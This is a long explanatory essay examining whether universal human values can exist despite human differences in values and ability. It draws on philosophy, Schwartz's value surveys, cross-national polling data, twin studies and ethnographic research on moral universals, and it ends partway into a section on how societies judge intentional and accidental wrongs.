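# Can there be universal human values if people differ in ability and in what they value?

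## What does it mean to call a value universal, and how could human differences count against it?

A universal value is a value that belongs in some way to all human beings. Writers in ethics, psychology and politics use the phrase in different senses. Some mean that everyone holds the value, some that everyone has reason to respect it whether or not they hold it, and some that it protects everyone. Philosophers dispute whether any such values exist, partly because people differ in what they care about and in what they can do.

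The word "value" is ambiguous. Psychologists use it for a broad goal, such as security or helpfulness, that a person treats as a guide across situations and ranks against other goals. Shalom Schwartz uses the word this way in his theory of basic human values, on which much survey research rests. Researchers can discover a person's values by asking, or by watching what the person gives up and for what. In ethics, the word usually has a normative sense, in which a value is something that people have reason to pursue or respect, whether or not they do. What a person values in the psychological sense can easily differ from what that person has reason to value. A miser, for example, values money above friendship and may be wrong to do so.

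### Five claims behind one word

Someone who calls a value universal may be making any of five claims.

1. All people, or nearly all, in fact hold the value. This is universal acceptance.
2. All people give the value the same place in their value priorities, meaning the order or weight they give to several values when these conflict.
3. All people would come to hold the value if they had their facts right and reasoned well. Philosophers call this supposed agreement convergence.
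4. The value gives reasons to everyone, including people who reject it. This is universal validity.
5. The value protects or counts everyone, whatever their abilities. This is universal scope.

Surveys and fieldwork can refute a claim that a value is universally accepted or that people share the same priorities. A claim that people would converge on a value after reflection is harder to test, because no one has observed a population that has finished reflecting. Claims about validity and scope are normative, so counting how many people accept a value cannot settle them on its own. Validity and scope also differ from each other. For example, a rule that everyone must obey the king would, if valid, bind everyone but protect only the king.

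If everyone alive valued loyalty to their own family, that value would be universal in acceptance but not in scope, because people who look after only their own relatives do nothing for an orphan who has none. People who share values could also prioritize them differently. In *Democracy as a Universal Value*, the economist Sen (1999) quotes an exchange from the *Analects* in which a governor tells Confucius of a man so upright that he denounced his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius answers that among his people upright men do otherwise, and that father and son cover up for each other. Both speakers could value family and integrity and still disagree about what a son should do when his father steals.

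Two well-known definitions match different claims from the list. Isaiah Berlin, in conversations that Ramin Jahanbegloo published in 1991, defined universal values as those that most people in nearly every place and period have actually shared, whether they stated them or only acted on them. This is universal acceptance, with some room for exceptions. Sen rejects acceptance as the test because he knows of no value, not even motherhood, to which nobody has ever objected. He defines a universal value as one that people anywhere may have reason to see as valuable. When Gandhi called non-violence a universal value, he knew that people everywhere were violent, and he meant that they had good reason to value non-violence.

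Sen's definition is more modest than it looks, because having reason to see democracy as valuable does not settle how much order or prosperity to give up for it. Two people could both satisfy the definition and still disagree about every hard case. Sen also grants that any claim that a value is universal involves a counterfactual about whether people might see some value in an idea they have not yet considered properly. His universal values therefore fall somewhere between convergence and validity.

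### The two challenges

The challenge from variation in values runs as follows.

1. People differ, between societies and within them, in the values they accept and in the order they give them.
2. For any proposed value, some people reject it, and some of them would go on rejecting it however well they reasoned.
3. (Bridging premise) A value gives reasons to everyone only if everyone accepts it or would accept it after reasoning well.
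4. So no value gives reasons to everyone.

The challenge from variation in ability has a different target, universal scope.

1. People differ in their abilities to reason, plan, control themselves and cooperate, and some people have very little of these abilities.
2. (Bridging premise) How far any value protects a person depends on how much of these abilities the person has.
3. So no value protects everyone equally.

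Each argument needs its bridging premise because of the gap between facts and values. David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that moral writers move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. The arguments here start from facts about what people accept or can do, and they end with conclusions about what people have reason to do and whom a value protects. Universalists face the same gap. If anthropologists found a value that every society accepted, that would not show that the value was valid, because societies can agree and be wrong, as most once were in holding that women should not govern.

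In the challenge from values, making the bridging premise more plausible makes the factual premise harder to establish. If the bridging premise requires that people actually accept a value, the factual premise is easy to establish, because almost any value has people who reject it. But the bridging premise is then hard to believe, since it implies that a slave-owner could cancel his reason to free his slaves simply by not caring about them. A bridging premise that requires only acceptance after good reasoning is more plausible, because a consideration that could never move a person, however clearly he thought, looks like a poor candidate for a reason he has. But the critic must then show that disagreement would outlast good reasoning, and a survey of what people think today cannot show that on its own. Much of the metaethical debate over the argument from disagreement concerns this tradeoff.

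Sen objects to requiring actual consent for a value to be universal, because there might then be no universal values. This is a weak argument against a relativist, who already expects there to be none. Sen has better evidence from people who have tried the value in question. He writes that democracy gained supporters as it spread, and that when the Indian government of the mid-1970s suspended basic rights and then called an election on the issue, one of the world's poorest electorates voted against the suspension. This evidence bears on convergence because it concerns what people come to think after experience. But it covers only one value and, in the Indian case, one country.

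The ability challenge has a long political history. Sen recounts that nineteenth-century theorists thought it natural to ask whether a country was "fit for democracy", and that the British, in refusing India independence, professed to worry about whether Indians could govern themselves. Switzerland did not let women vote until about 25 years before Sen wrote. He answers that a country becomes fit *through* democracy. If people gain political competence partly by taking part in politics, then denying them the vote because they lack competence helps keep them from gaining it.

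That reply works against claims about whole nations and about women, where the supposed inability was either false or a result of the exclusion. It is much weaker for a person with a severe intellectual disability that no change in institutions would remove. Here the defender of universal scope has to attack the bridging premise directly and explain why protection should not vary with ability. Defenders of basic equality, the claim that all people have the same fundamental moral status, try to do this.

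A related challenge concerns validity. People cannot have a duty to do what they are unable to do, so a value that calls for deliberation or self-restraint seems unable to bind those who lack the capacity for either. This may well be right, but it is a smaller problem for the universalist than it first appears, because a value can still protect people whom it does not bind. A man with advanced dementia, for example, may have no duty to respect his neighbour's property, because he can no longer grasp what property is, but it is still wrong for his neighbour to rob him.

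### How universal is a psychological universal?

Both challenges start from facts about variation, but "people differ" is too vague to assess. In a 2005 paper on psychological universals, the cultural psychologists Ara Norenzayan and Steven Heine proposed a finer scale for mental processes and strategies in general. They sorted these by three tests: whether people in every culture have the process, whether they use it for the same purpose, and whether it is equally accessible, meaning that people turn to it about as readily and as often.

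| Level | Present in every culture | Same purpose everywhere | Equally accessible everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility universal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Functional universal | Yes | Yes | No |
| Existential universal | Yes | No | No |
| Nonuniversal | No | Does not arise | Does not arise |

Arithmetic on an imagined abacus is nonuniversal, since people who have never encountered an abacus cannot do it. Applying the scale to values helps researchers avoid the common mistake of overstating how universal a value is. A researcher who finds traces of respect for elders in every society studied can so far call it only an existential universal. One society might use it to settle disputes and another only at funerals, and it might govern daily life in some places but rarely come to mind in others. To claim more, the researcher needs evidence about what people use the value for and how strongly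 it influences them. Even showing that it is an accessibility universal would establish only that people accept it, leaving its validity and scope open.

### Variation within groups and between them

Comparisons of values and abilities usually begin with group averages, which can mislead readers about individuals. The total variation consists of differences among members of the same group (within-group variation) and differences between the groups' averages (between-group variation).

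In a hypothetical example, people in two equally large countries rate the importance of tradition from 0 to 100. Each country's ratings form a bell curve with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 10 points. The average is 50 in one country and 55 in the other, a difference of half a standard deviation, which psychologists write as *d* = 0.5.

The two curves cross at 52.5, midway between the averages. About 40% of people in the higher-scoring country fall below that point, and about 40% in the lower-scoring country fall above it. Together they make up the area the curves share, so the overlap is about 80%. Someone guessing a person's country from the rating would be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% by tossing a coin.

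Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, shows how much of the variation lies within countries and how much between them. Within each country it is 10² = 100. The mean of the two countries together is 52.5, and each country's own mean is 2.5 points away from it, which adds 2.5² = 6.25 between countries. The total is 106.25, of which 6.25 is 5.9%, so about 94% of the variation is among people of the same country. Del Giudice (2022), in *Measuring Sex Differences and Similarities*, gives the general formula for the between-group share, *d*²/(*d*² + 4). The 80% and the 6% measure different things, so they need not add up to 100.

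Real data can look much like this. Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, compared trust in science among 2,202 Americans and 911 Yemenis. The Yemenis trusted science more, by about half a standard deviation, which was far too large a gap to be chance, but the two groups had 80% of their responses in common. Experts misjudge such cases too. Schuetze and Yan (2023), in *Psychology Faculty Overestimate the Magnitude of Cohen's d Effect Sizes*, asked 261 academic psychologists to match values of *d* to pictures of overlapping curves. The psychologists overestimated *d* by an average of half a standard deviation.

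Where people's answers fall on the scale matters as well as how far apart they are. Among the 60 countries that Hanel and colleagues examined, the widest gap in trust in science was between India and Libya, whose responses overlapped by only 42%. Yet every country's average was on the trusting side of the midpoint. This is some evidence of wide acceptance, but well short of universal acceptance. The Indian average was 6.05 on a ten-point scale with a standard deviation of 2.10, so a large minority of Indian respondents almost certainly fell below the midpoint.

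Group differences can still matter when the overlap is large. The figures above assume bell curves with equal spread, and the 6% also assumes groups of equal size. Del Giudice adds that noisy measurement makes differences look smaller than they are, and that modest differences between group averages lead to larger differences at the extremes. In the imaginary countries, people who rate tradition above 70 are nearly three times as common in the higher-scoring country. Small differences on many traits can also add up. Men's and women's faces differ only moderately in any single feature, but observers who see the whole face tell the sexes apart more than 95% of the time. Two societies might likewise overlap heavily on each value and still have recognisably different outlooks.

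A small between-group share of the variation also doesn't help the universalist much. It counts against the idea that each society has its own uniform set of values. But if 94% of the variation is among people in the same country, neighbours who reject each other's values are as much of a problem for universal acceptance as distant peoples who reject each other's values.

### What heritability measures

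Researchers often cite a heritability figure to explain where differences in values and abilities come from. In the simplest account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability*, a trait is heritable if offspring resemble their parents in it more than they resemble a random member of the population. Heritability is measured as the share of a trait's variation, in one population at one time, that is associated with genetic differences. An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two students, one 6′2″ and the other 4′2″. Suppose both were cloned and each clone was raised in the other student's environment. Genes would explain the difference in height if the clones grew as tall as their originals, and the environment would explain it if the heights swapped. The result would most likely fall somewhere in between.

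Heritability describes differences across a population, so a heritability of 50% does not mean that half of any one person's height comes from genes. Bourrat (2022) notes that the statistician R. A. Fisher warned in 1918 against "loose phrases about the 'percentage of causation'" that confuse the individual with the population. Philosophers still dispute whether heritability has any causal meaning. Even if it does, it cannot show how genes produce a trait because, according to the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the methods behind it give no information about causal mechanisms.

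Heritability can also change with the environment. Suppose that genetic differences contribute 50 units of variance in height and environmental differences another 50, so heritability is 50%. If every child then gets enough to eat and the environmental part shrinks to 10 units, heritability rises to 50/60, or 83%, although nobody's genes have changed. A highly heritable trait may still respond strongly to a new environment.

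High heritability within groups also does not explain why the groups differ. In the standard illustration, from 1970, the geneticist Richard Lewontin imagined sowing two handfuls of seed from the same mixed bag, one in evenly rich soil and the other in evenly poor soil. The differences in height within each plot are all genetic, but the difference between the plots' averages comes entirely from the soil.

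High heritability for a value means that people differ in it and that their genetic differences contribute to those differences, so it is easily misread as a sign of a shared human nature. Genes direct the growth of two legs in almost everyone, but the heritability of leg number is close to zero because people who differ in it usually do so through accident or illness. An evolved value that everyone held with equal strength would have no heritability either, because there would be no variation to explain.

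## How much do people differ in what they say they value?

Most of the evidence on what people value comes from surveys, and many of those surveys use Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. Schwartz thinks all people have to meet their biological needs, coordinate with one another, and help their groups survive. They need words for these goals to explain and justify what they do, and Schwartz takes values to be those goals. Hedonism, for example, is based on the body's need for pleasure, and conformity is based on the need to live with others without constant friction.

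Schwartz derived ten kinds of value in this way. Acting on one value often gets in the way of another. For example, a man who pushes his brother out of the family business gains power at the expense of benevolence. *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994) therefore arranges the ten values in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting values opposite. The order is self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity and tradition (which share a segment), benevolence, and universalism, which is next to self-direction. Values of independence and novelty lie opposite those of order and custom, and values of personal success opposite those of concern for other people.

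Researchers test the circle by checking how people's ratings of different values correlate within a country. If people who care more than most about power tend to care less than most about universalism, the two values belong on opposite sides. Schwartz and others ran this analysis separately in dozens of countries and found much the same pattern in nearly all of them. This is evidence that people everywhere face similar tradeoffs, though they may settle them differently. A monk who puts universalism above power and a stockbroker who does the opposite could both fit the circle.

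In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012), Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues divided the circle into nineteen narrower values. For example, they split universalism into tolerance, concern for people in general and care for nature. Most of the evidence below uses the original ten values.

The Schwartz Value Survey lists 56 or 57 single values, such as equality or loyalty, each with a short explanation. Respondents rate how important each one is as a guiding principle in their own lives, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") through 0 (not important) to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Researchers then average the ratings under each of the ten headings. A later questionnaire is easier to answer because respondents read short portraits of people, such as someone who loves adventure and taking risks, and judge how similar each person is to them.

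Some people, and some whole populations, give high ratings to everything. Researchers usually correct for this by removing differences in average rating, so that a score measures a value's priority relative to the other values on the list. The corrected scores therefore can't be used to tell whether one country cares more about values in general than another does. The survey is also poorly suited to finding people who reject a value, because its scale has seven degrees of approval and only one of opposition.

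### A common order of priorities

In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) looked for similarities in data from 63 nations. They had representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations, and about 19,000 students from 54. The table gives the average rank of each value in each of these three sets of samples.

| Value | Central goal | 13 national samples | Teachers | Students |
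|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Welfare of people one is close to | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | 2= | 2 | 2 |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people, and of nature | 2= | 3 | 3 |
| Security | Safety and stability | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Conformity | Restraint from upsetting others or breaking norms | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | 6 | 6 | 4 |
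| Hedonism | Pleasure | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Tradition | Respect for custom and religion | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Power | Control over people and resources | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Schwartz and Bardi then correlated each sample's average ratings of the ten values with the averages of the other samples in its set. A correlation of 1 means that the ratings rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means no relation. The correlation was at least .80 in 83% of the samples. The mean was .92 for the national samples, .90 for teachers and .91 for students. Agreement was also high outside the West. Among teachers, the mean correlation was .91 in Western Europe, .89 in East Asia and .94 in Latin America.

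Africa was the main exception, with averages of .80 for teacher samples and .73 for student samples. The average person in every black African sample put conformity first and gave unusually little weight to self-direction, as did students in Fiji and the Philippines. Poor data explain some of this, because respondents in six samples, from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, did not clearly distinguish several of the values. But the African samples agreed too closely with one another (.92 for teachers and .94 for students) for poor data to be the whole explanation. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that large households, with more than ten members on average, need firm rules and give children little privacy in which to develop independent habits. They therefore limit their claim to societies that are at least minimally industrialised.

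This exception may matter more than it appears to from the averages. The 13 national samples include no black African population and nobody from India. The South African sample consists of employed white people in one town, and the Chinese sample of factory workers in Shanghai. The samples of teachers and students cover far more countries, but teachers and students have had more schooling than most of their compatriots, and schooling may make people's values more alike.

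A high correlation can also hide differences that matter in practice. American students put benevolence first and power last, as usual, but they ranked achievement second, hedonism third and universalism only seventh. Teachers in Singapore put security first and self-direction fifth. People whose rankings differ this much might agree that kindness is good and still disagree about taxes, schools or how much an adult daughter owes her parents.

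### Average rankings and individual people

All of these correlations compare one average with another, and averaging removes most of what makes individuals different. Suppose that each person's ratings consist of a profile common to humanity plus that person's own deviations from it. Let *r* be the correlation between one person's ratings and the common profile, and suppose that different people's deviations are independent. With ratings scaled to a variance of 1, the deviations of a single person have a variance of 1 − *r*². In the average of *n* people, the common part keeps its size but the variance of the deviations shrinks to (1 − *r*²)/*n*. The average therefore correlates with the common profile at

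*r* / √(*r*² + (1 − *r*²)/*n*).

If *r* is .50, the shared profile accounts for only a quarter of the variance in a person's ratings, and the ratings of two randomly chosen people correlate at just .25. But the average of 100 such people's ratings correlates with the profile at .50/√(.25 + .0075), or about .985. Even if *r* were .20, so that hardly anyone's ratings resembled the profile, the average of 100 people's ratings would still correlate with it at .90, about as high as the correlations Schwartz and Bardi found.

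In reality the deviations are not independent, because people in one country share laws, schools and often a religion. Averaging compatriots does not remove the deviations they share, which would explain why national averages correlate at around .92 with the overall pattern and not closer to 1. But if individuals correlate at .50 with the common profile and the averages of very large samples correlate at .92, only about 6% of the variance in people's deviations has to be shared with their compatriots.

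The calculation shows that the 83% figure is compatible with most neighbours having quite different priorities, so the figure is weak evidence that individuals share them. The calculation doesn't show that individuals actually vary this much. An average ranking may not even describe a typical person. If half of a country put tradition first and half put it last, its average rank would be somewhere in the middle, even though nobody ranked it there.

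*Cultural Normativity Index* (Vader, 2025) scores how closely each person matches the average profile of their society in beliefs, values, norms and personality. Vader starts from the premise that members of a culture share its outlook to different degrees. National averages cannot show these differences, so researchers have to compare each person with their society.

### How much variation lies between countries?

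Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined how much value priorities vary across countries and how far people within a country share them. They used three measures of values: the Schwartz Value Survey with students and teachers in 67 countries, the portrait questionnaire in 19 European countries, and questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries and rejected strong claims that culture determines values. Values concerning autonomy, competence and relationships were both important and widely agreed on. Only conformity values showed the pattern expected of an outlook shared within a culture, which fits the African results.

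Economists have found much the same by asking people about choices. In *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) measured six preferences among 80,000 people in 76 countries that together have about 90% of the world's population. They chose the questions that best predicted people's behaviour in experiments.

| Preference | Main questions | Variation between countries |
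|---|---|---|
| Patience | Money today or more money in a year | 13.5% |
| Altruism | How much of an unexpected €1,000 to donate | 12.3% |
| Positive reciprocity | How valuable a gift to give a helpful stranger | 12.0% |
| Risk taking | A sure payment or a lottery | 9.0% |
| Trust | Whether other people have only the best intentions | 8.2% |
| Negative reciprocity | Willingness to take revenge or punish unfairness | 7.0% |

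Between 86.5% and 93% of the variation was among people in the same country. But for each preference, about four-fifths of all pairs of countries differed by more than chance could easily explain.

The percentages in the table are probably too low. When someone misunderstands a question or answers carelessly, the error adds to the variation among individuals but mostly cancels out in the national average. Suppose that 10% of the measured variation is between countries and 90% is within them, and that 40 of those 90 points are error. Without that error, the share between countries would be 10 out of 60, or 17%. Better measurement would make countries look more distinct, but it would have to remove a great deal of error before the differences between countries exceeded the differences within them.

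The share of variation that country accounts for also depends heavily on the subject. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"*, compared 243 variables from the World Values Survey and related data, covering up to 147,260 people in 88 countries. On average, country accounted for 31% of the variation on questions about sexuality and 26% on questions about religion, but only 9% on questions about science and technology. It accounted for very little of the variation in how important people said their family was. Differences between countries did not exceed differences within them on any question. The estimates depend somewhat on which countries take part, since results with many extra European countries correlated at only .60 with results without them.

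These findings are hard to reconcile with a 2010 claim by Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, two leading analysts of the World Values Survey, that differences between nations dwarf those within nations. They were comparing scores that combine several questions, which removes some of the error in individual answers, so part of the conflict may come from the method. But on single questions the claim is wrong, even for questions about religion and sex.

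Hanel and colleagues grouped people by gender, age, education, income, religion and country, and measured how far the groups overlapped on 22 variables, including values, moral attitudes and trust. The average overlap was above 90%, and it was lowest for countries. But they calculated the overlap for each variable separately. If two countries overlapped by 90% on each of ten unrelated values, with bell curves of equal spread, their overlap on all ten together would be about 69%. Schwartz's values are related to each other, so the true figure for any two countries could be higher or lower.

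Together, these studies give universalists reasonable support for the modest claim that a number of broad values are widely accepted in most of the countries studied, but not for the claim that people share the same priorities. Relativists who hold that moral truth is relative to a society's standards also have to say whose standards those are when its members rank them so differently.

### The same value, different acts

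Two people can rate a value the same but have different behaviour in mind. When thinking of family security, one may picture locking the door at night and the other sending money home. In a separate paper from 2018, Paul Hanel and several co-authors tested whether countries differ more in the behaviour people associate with values than in how important people consider those values. They first asked 630 students in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom what people do to put particular values into practice. The typical examples differed between the countries and also varied a great deal within each one.

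Hanel and his co-authors then showed examples to another 677 students and asked which value each one expressed. The students could usually match an example to the right value, even when only people in another country had come up with that example. So the students seem to have understood the values in much the same way but differed in which acts came to mind first.

This result supports both sides. If people can recognise unfamiliar behaviour as an expression of loyalty or equality, they have something in common to argue from, and the differences between countries are less deep than they look. But abstract values are easy to endorse because they commit people to little. Nearly everyone can favour respect for parents when nobody has said whether it requires obeying them about whom to marry. Agreement on abstract values therefore overstates agreement on conduct, and the large national differences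 over sexuality in the World Values Survey give an early indication of how large the overstatement is.

### Why people in the same country differ

If most of the variation is within countries, national culture cannot explain most of it. Twin studies try to separate some of the other causes. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins resemble each other more closely in their values than fraternal twins do, researchers attribute the extra resemblance to genes.

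In the simplest calculation, heritability is twice the difference between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins. Suppose identical twins correlate at .40 on some value and fraternal twins at .25. Heritability is then 2 × (.40 − .25), or 30%. Subtracting this from the identical twins' correlation leaves 10%, which is attributed to growing up in the same family. The remaining 60% of the variation is due to experiences the twins did not share and to measurement error. The calculation assumes that parents and others do not treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect their values.

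Studying twins who grew up apart avoids much of that assumption. In a 1992 study, Lauren Keller, Thomas Bouchard and colleagues asked 23 identical and 20 fraternal pairs of such twins what they valued in a job, such as achievement, status or safety. On average, about 40% of the variation in their answers was associated with genetic differences. The estimate is imprecise because the study had only 43 pairs, and what people want from a job is a small part of what they value. Later studies that used Schwartz's values also generally found a genetic contribution, which varied by value.

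These studies count against the idea that people's values come only from what their society taught them. But they don't support universalism either. If some of the differences in priorities are related to genetic differences, giving everyone the same upbringing and schooling would probably not make them all rank their values alike.

### Are countries becoming more alike?

Between 1981 and 2022, interviewers for the World Values Survey questioned 406,185 people in 76 countries that took part at least twice. Forty questions about values appeared in all seven rounds, and national averages moved further apart on 27 of them. These results give little support to the many social scientists who expected values to become more similar as countries traded more, grew richer and watched the same films.

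The countries diverged most over tolerance and obedience. The spread of national averages grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% on whether obedience is an important quality in children. Between the first survey and the latest, the share of people who named obedience as important fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. On the most divergent questions, Western countries moved steadily towards individual freedom, while averages in Asia and Africa stayed much the same.

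Countries can diverge in this sense while moving in the same direction. Between about 2000 and 2020, the average rating of homosexuality as justifiable, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. People in both places became more accepting, but the gap between them grew by half. A universalist could take this as slow movement towards the same view. A critic could answer that nobody knows whether Hong Kong will keep moving, and the survey can't show whether it will.

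Most of the divergence happened in the earlier rounds. Among 33 countries with data for each decade, national values became more distinctive between the 1990s and the 2000s, but not between the 2000s and the 2010s. Neighbouring countries have become more alike even as the world as a whole has become less so, and disagreement within countries shows no general trend. The 40 questions lean towards religion, child-rearing and personal morality, so they are a poor test of whether people still share Schwartz's broader values. The answers do show that four decades of growing trade and contact did not bring countries closer together on these questions.

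### Can surveys measure values fairly?

Translation could affect these rankings. The Schwartz Value Survey existed in 39 languages by the time of the 2001 comparison, and translators checked each version by translating it back into the original language. Schwartz and Bardi argue that because each translation is a slightly different set of questions, the similar rankings cannot depend on the exact wording. This argument works well against random translation errors but less well against errors shared by all the versions, since they all translate the same list. When Schwartz and Bardi split the items at random into two halves, the two halves' ratings of the ten values correlated at .82 on average. The ranking is therefore fairly stable, but it depends somewhat on which items represent each value.

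Even a perfect translation may not produce comparable scores, because a 5 in one country may express the same conviction as a 6 in another. If a one-point difference means the same everywhere, researchers can compare how values relate to each other or to behaviour. To compare national averages, they also need people with equally strong convictions to give equal ratings. Eldad Davidov, Peter Schmidt and Schwartz tested the short portrait questionnaire in 20 European countries in 2008. They found that relationships could be compared across all 20, but averages only within certain subsets of countries. The evidence for the circle is therefore more reliable than comparisons of how much two countries value tradition.

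Two reasonable survey questions about the same value can also produce different rankings of countries. When Falk and colleagues compared their measures with similar questions in the World Values Survey, the national averages for trust correlated at .49, but those for altruism correlated at only .20. The World Values Survey question on altruism asks about doing something for the good of society, whereas Falk and colleagues asked about giving to good causes.

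People's answers also reflect habits that have little to do with the question. Some people agree with almost anything. Others judge themselves against their compatriots, so a helpful woman in a very helpful country may call herself average. The second habit could make countries look more similar than they are. Fischer and Schwartz checked for both kinds of distortion and concluded that neither explained their results. Earlier work had found that Schwartz's circle fits somewhat less well in less developed societies. Strack and Dobewall then removed the tendency to agree from answers in 98 samples from 33 European countries, and described the pattern in less developed societies as an ellipse, in which people differ less along one of the two main axes than along the other. This qualifies Schwartz's model but does not seriously undermine it.

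A harder problem is that people may put benevolence first and power last because they know they are supposed to. Schwartz and Bardi reply that ratings predict behaviour such as voting and cooperation in many countries, and that in Finland and Israel people who were keen to make a good impression did not rate values as more important than others did. But both replies concern differences between individuals. If everyone exaggerated their benevolence by the same amount, benevolence would rise in the ranking without affecting any of those correlations. Schwartz and Bardi's own explanation of the ranking makes this more likely. They argue that societies teach and reward the values that help groups function, and describe their theory as an account of why some values are more socially desirable than others. The ranking could then be good evidence of what people everywhere think they ought to value,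 but weaker evidence of what they would give up for those values.

Finally, respondents can only rate values that are on the list. Schwartz and Bardi report that researchers in 18 countries added up to six values that they thought were missing, and that each correlated with the existing values it was expected to resemble. This is somewhat reassuring, but these researchers were already working with the theory, and a value can correlate with others and still be distinct. The later list of nineteen values includes humility and "face" (one's public image), which were not listed separately among the original ten. The survey has become common, including in business research (Ralston, Egri and colleagues, 2011), so many apparently independent studies would have the same omissions.

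A list of values drawn up outside the West can reveal differences that a Western list misses. In 1987 the psychologist Michael Bond and an international team published a survey that asked students in 22 countries about 40 values suggested by Chinese scholars, including thrift, persistence and a sense of shame. Three of the four dimensions they found resembled those the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede had identified with a Western questionnaire. The fourth, which contrasted persistence and thrift with respect for tradition and saving face, had no counterpart in his work. Hofstede later added it to his own theory as long-term orientation.

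## Do societies agree about which acts are right and wrong?

Societies that agree on abstract values may still disagree about conduct. Researchers have studied this by searching anthropologists' reports for praise and blame, asking people to judge stories, and watching people divide real money. The reports showed a great deal of agreement, but how people judged the stories and divided the money differed widely between societies.

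### Seven kinds of cooperation

*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. Relatives share genes, so evolution can favour helping them. People who trade favours have to deal with those who take and never give back. Two men who want the same field can avoid a fight by splitting it or leaving it to whoever had it first. Based on problems like these, the theory predicts that people in every society will regard seven kinds of behaviour as good.

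The evidence came from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies (detailed accounts of a people, usually by someone who has lived among them). Curry and colleagues used a sample of 60 societies from six regions, designed to be varied and to include few closely related societies. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms, and two of the researchers read every paragraph for signs that people considered any of the seven behaviours good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, checked the 1,426 paragraphs that looked relevant. After resolving their disagreements, the readers had 962 observations.

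| Behaviour | Observations of approval | Observations of disapproval | Societies with recorded approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping relatives | 214 | 0 | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 0 | 73% |
| Returning favours and injuries | 151 | 0 | 72% |
| Being brave | 101 | 0 | 53% |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 0 | 58% |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 0 | 15% |
| Respecting property | 218 | 1 | 90% |

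The one exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where a man who stole openly could win admiration for his dominance.

Curry and colleagues counted a behaviour as a candidate for a universal rule if no society condemned it. They did not require evidence that every society approved of it, and they had no such evidence for any of the seven behaviours. Some of the gaps probably exist because ethnographers wrote about other things, since societies with more paragraphs written about them also showed more of the seven behaviours. But a gap in the record is weak evidence that a society approves. The readers found approval of dividing disputed resources in only nine societies. If 28% of all societies disapproved of it, a random sample of nine would include no disapproving society about one time in twenty. For property, with 54 societies, a disapproval rate of about 5% would give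 the same chance.

The coding rules also made agreement easier to find. A bare mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval, although the approving tone may come from the ethnographer's choice of English words. Respect for property included not stealing "from your group at least", so a people who raided their neighbours' cattle but not each other's would still count as respecting property. The readers often disagreed about whether a paragraph expressed a moral judgement, especially when it concerned dividing resources. But the main result depends on whether the judgements were favourable, and the readers never disagreed about that.

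In a comment published with the paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom asks what would falsify the theory. It allows people to condemn a cooperative act, such as loyalty among bank robbers, when the act gets in the way of some greater cooperation. Curry and colleagues similarly explain the Chuukese thief by saying that admiration for dominance outweighed respect for property. Explanations like these could account for almost any counterexample. But the count does not depend on the theory. The readers could have found societies that despised people for helping relatives, and they found none.

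Bloom also points out that people everywhere moralise about sex and the treatment of the dead, which are hard to describe as problems of cooperation. Curry and colleagues reply that corpses can spread disease and that much sexual morality may concern cooperation. But they did not code sexual morality, and national averages in the World Values Survey differ most on sexuality. Their seven behaviours may therefore come from the part of morality where agreement is easiest to find.

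Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, used a computer program to extend the search to 256 societies. They listed words connected with each behaviour, such as "birthright" for property and "cowardly" for a failure of bravery, and the program counted those words in 9,653 paragraphs. Words for most of the seven behaviours appeared in most societies, with only small differences between regions.

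This evidence is much weaker than the first study's, because a program that counts words cannot distinguish praise of family loyalty from criticism of it. The program also produced many false positives. In the original 60 societies, it marked 579 paragraphs as about family values, but human readers had coded only 110 of them that way. It predicted fairness in 58% of those societies, while the readers found it in 15%.

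Alfano and colleagues read some of the paragraphs themselves and found several apparent counterexamples. Bedouin took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle, and Pashtun parents encouraged children to steal as a sign of self-reliance. The !Kung of southern Africa did not idealize brave fighters and made heroes of healers instead. Alfano and colleagues treat these cases as competition between shared values. That explanation works well for cattle raiding, where courage competes with respect for property, but less well for the !Kung, who seem not to have cared much for courage in fighting.

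### Accidents and excuses

In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) asked whether people everywhere judge deliberate wrongs more harshly than accidental ones. They told short stories to 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale, including the Hadza, who hunt and gather in Tanzania, and the Himba, who herd cattle in Namibia. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine. In the stories, someone stole a bag, hit a person, poisoned a village well or broke a food taboo. Some versions described the act as deliberate or accidental, and others gave the person a motive for doing it or for avoiding it. Listeners rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the person's reputation.

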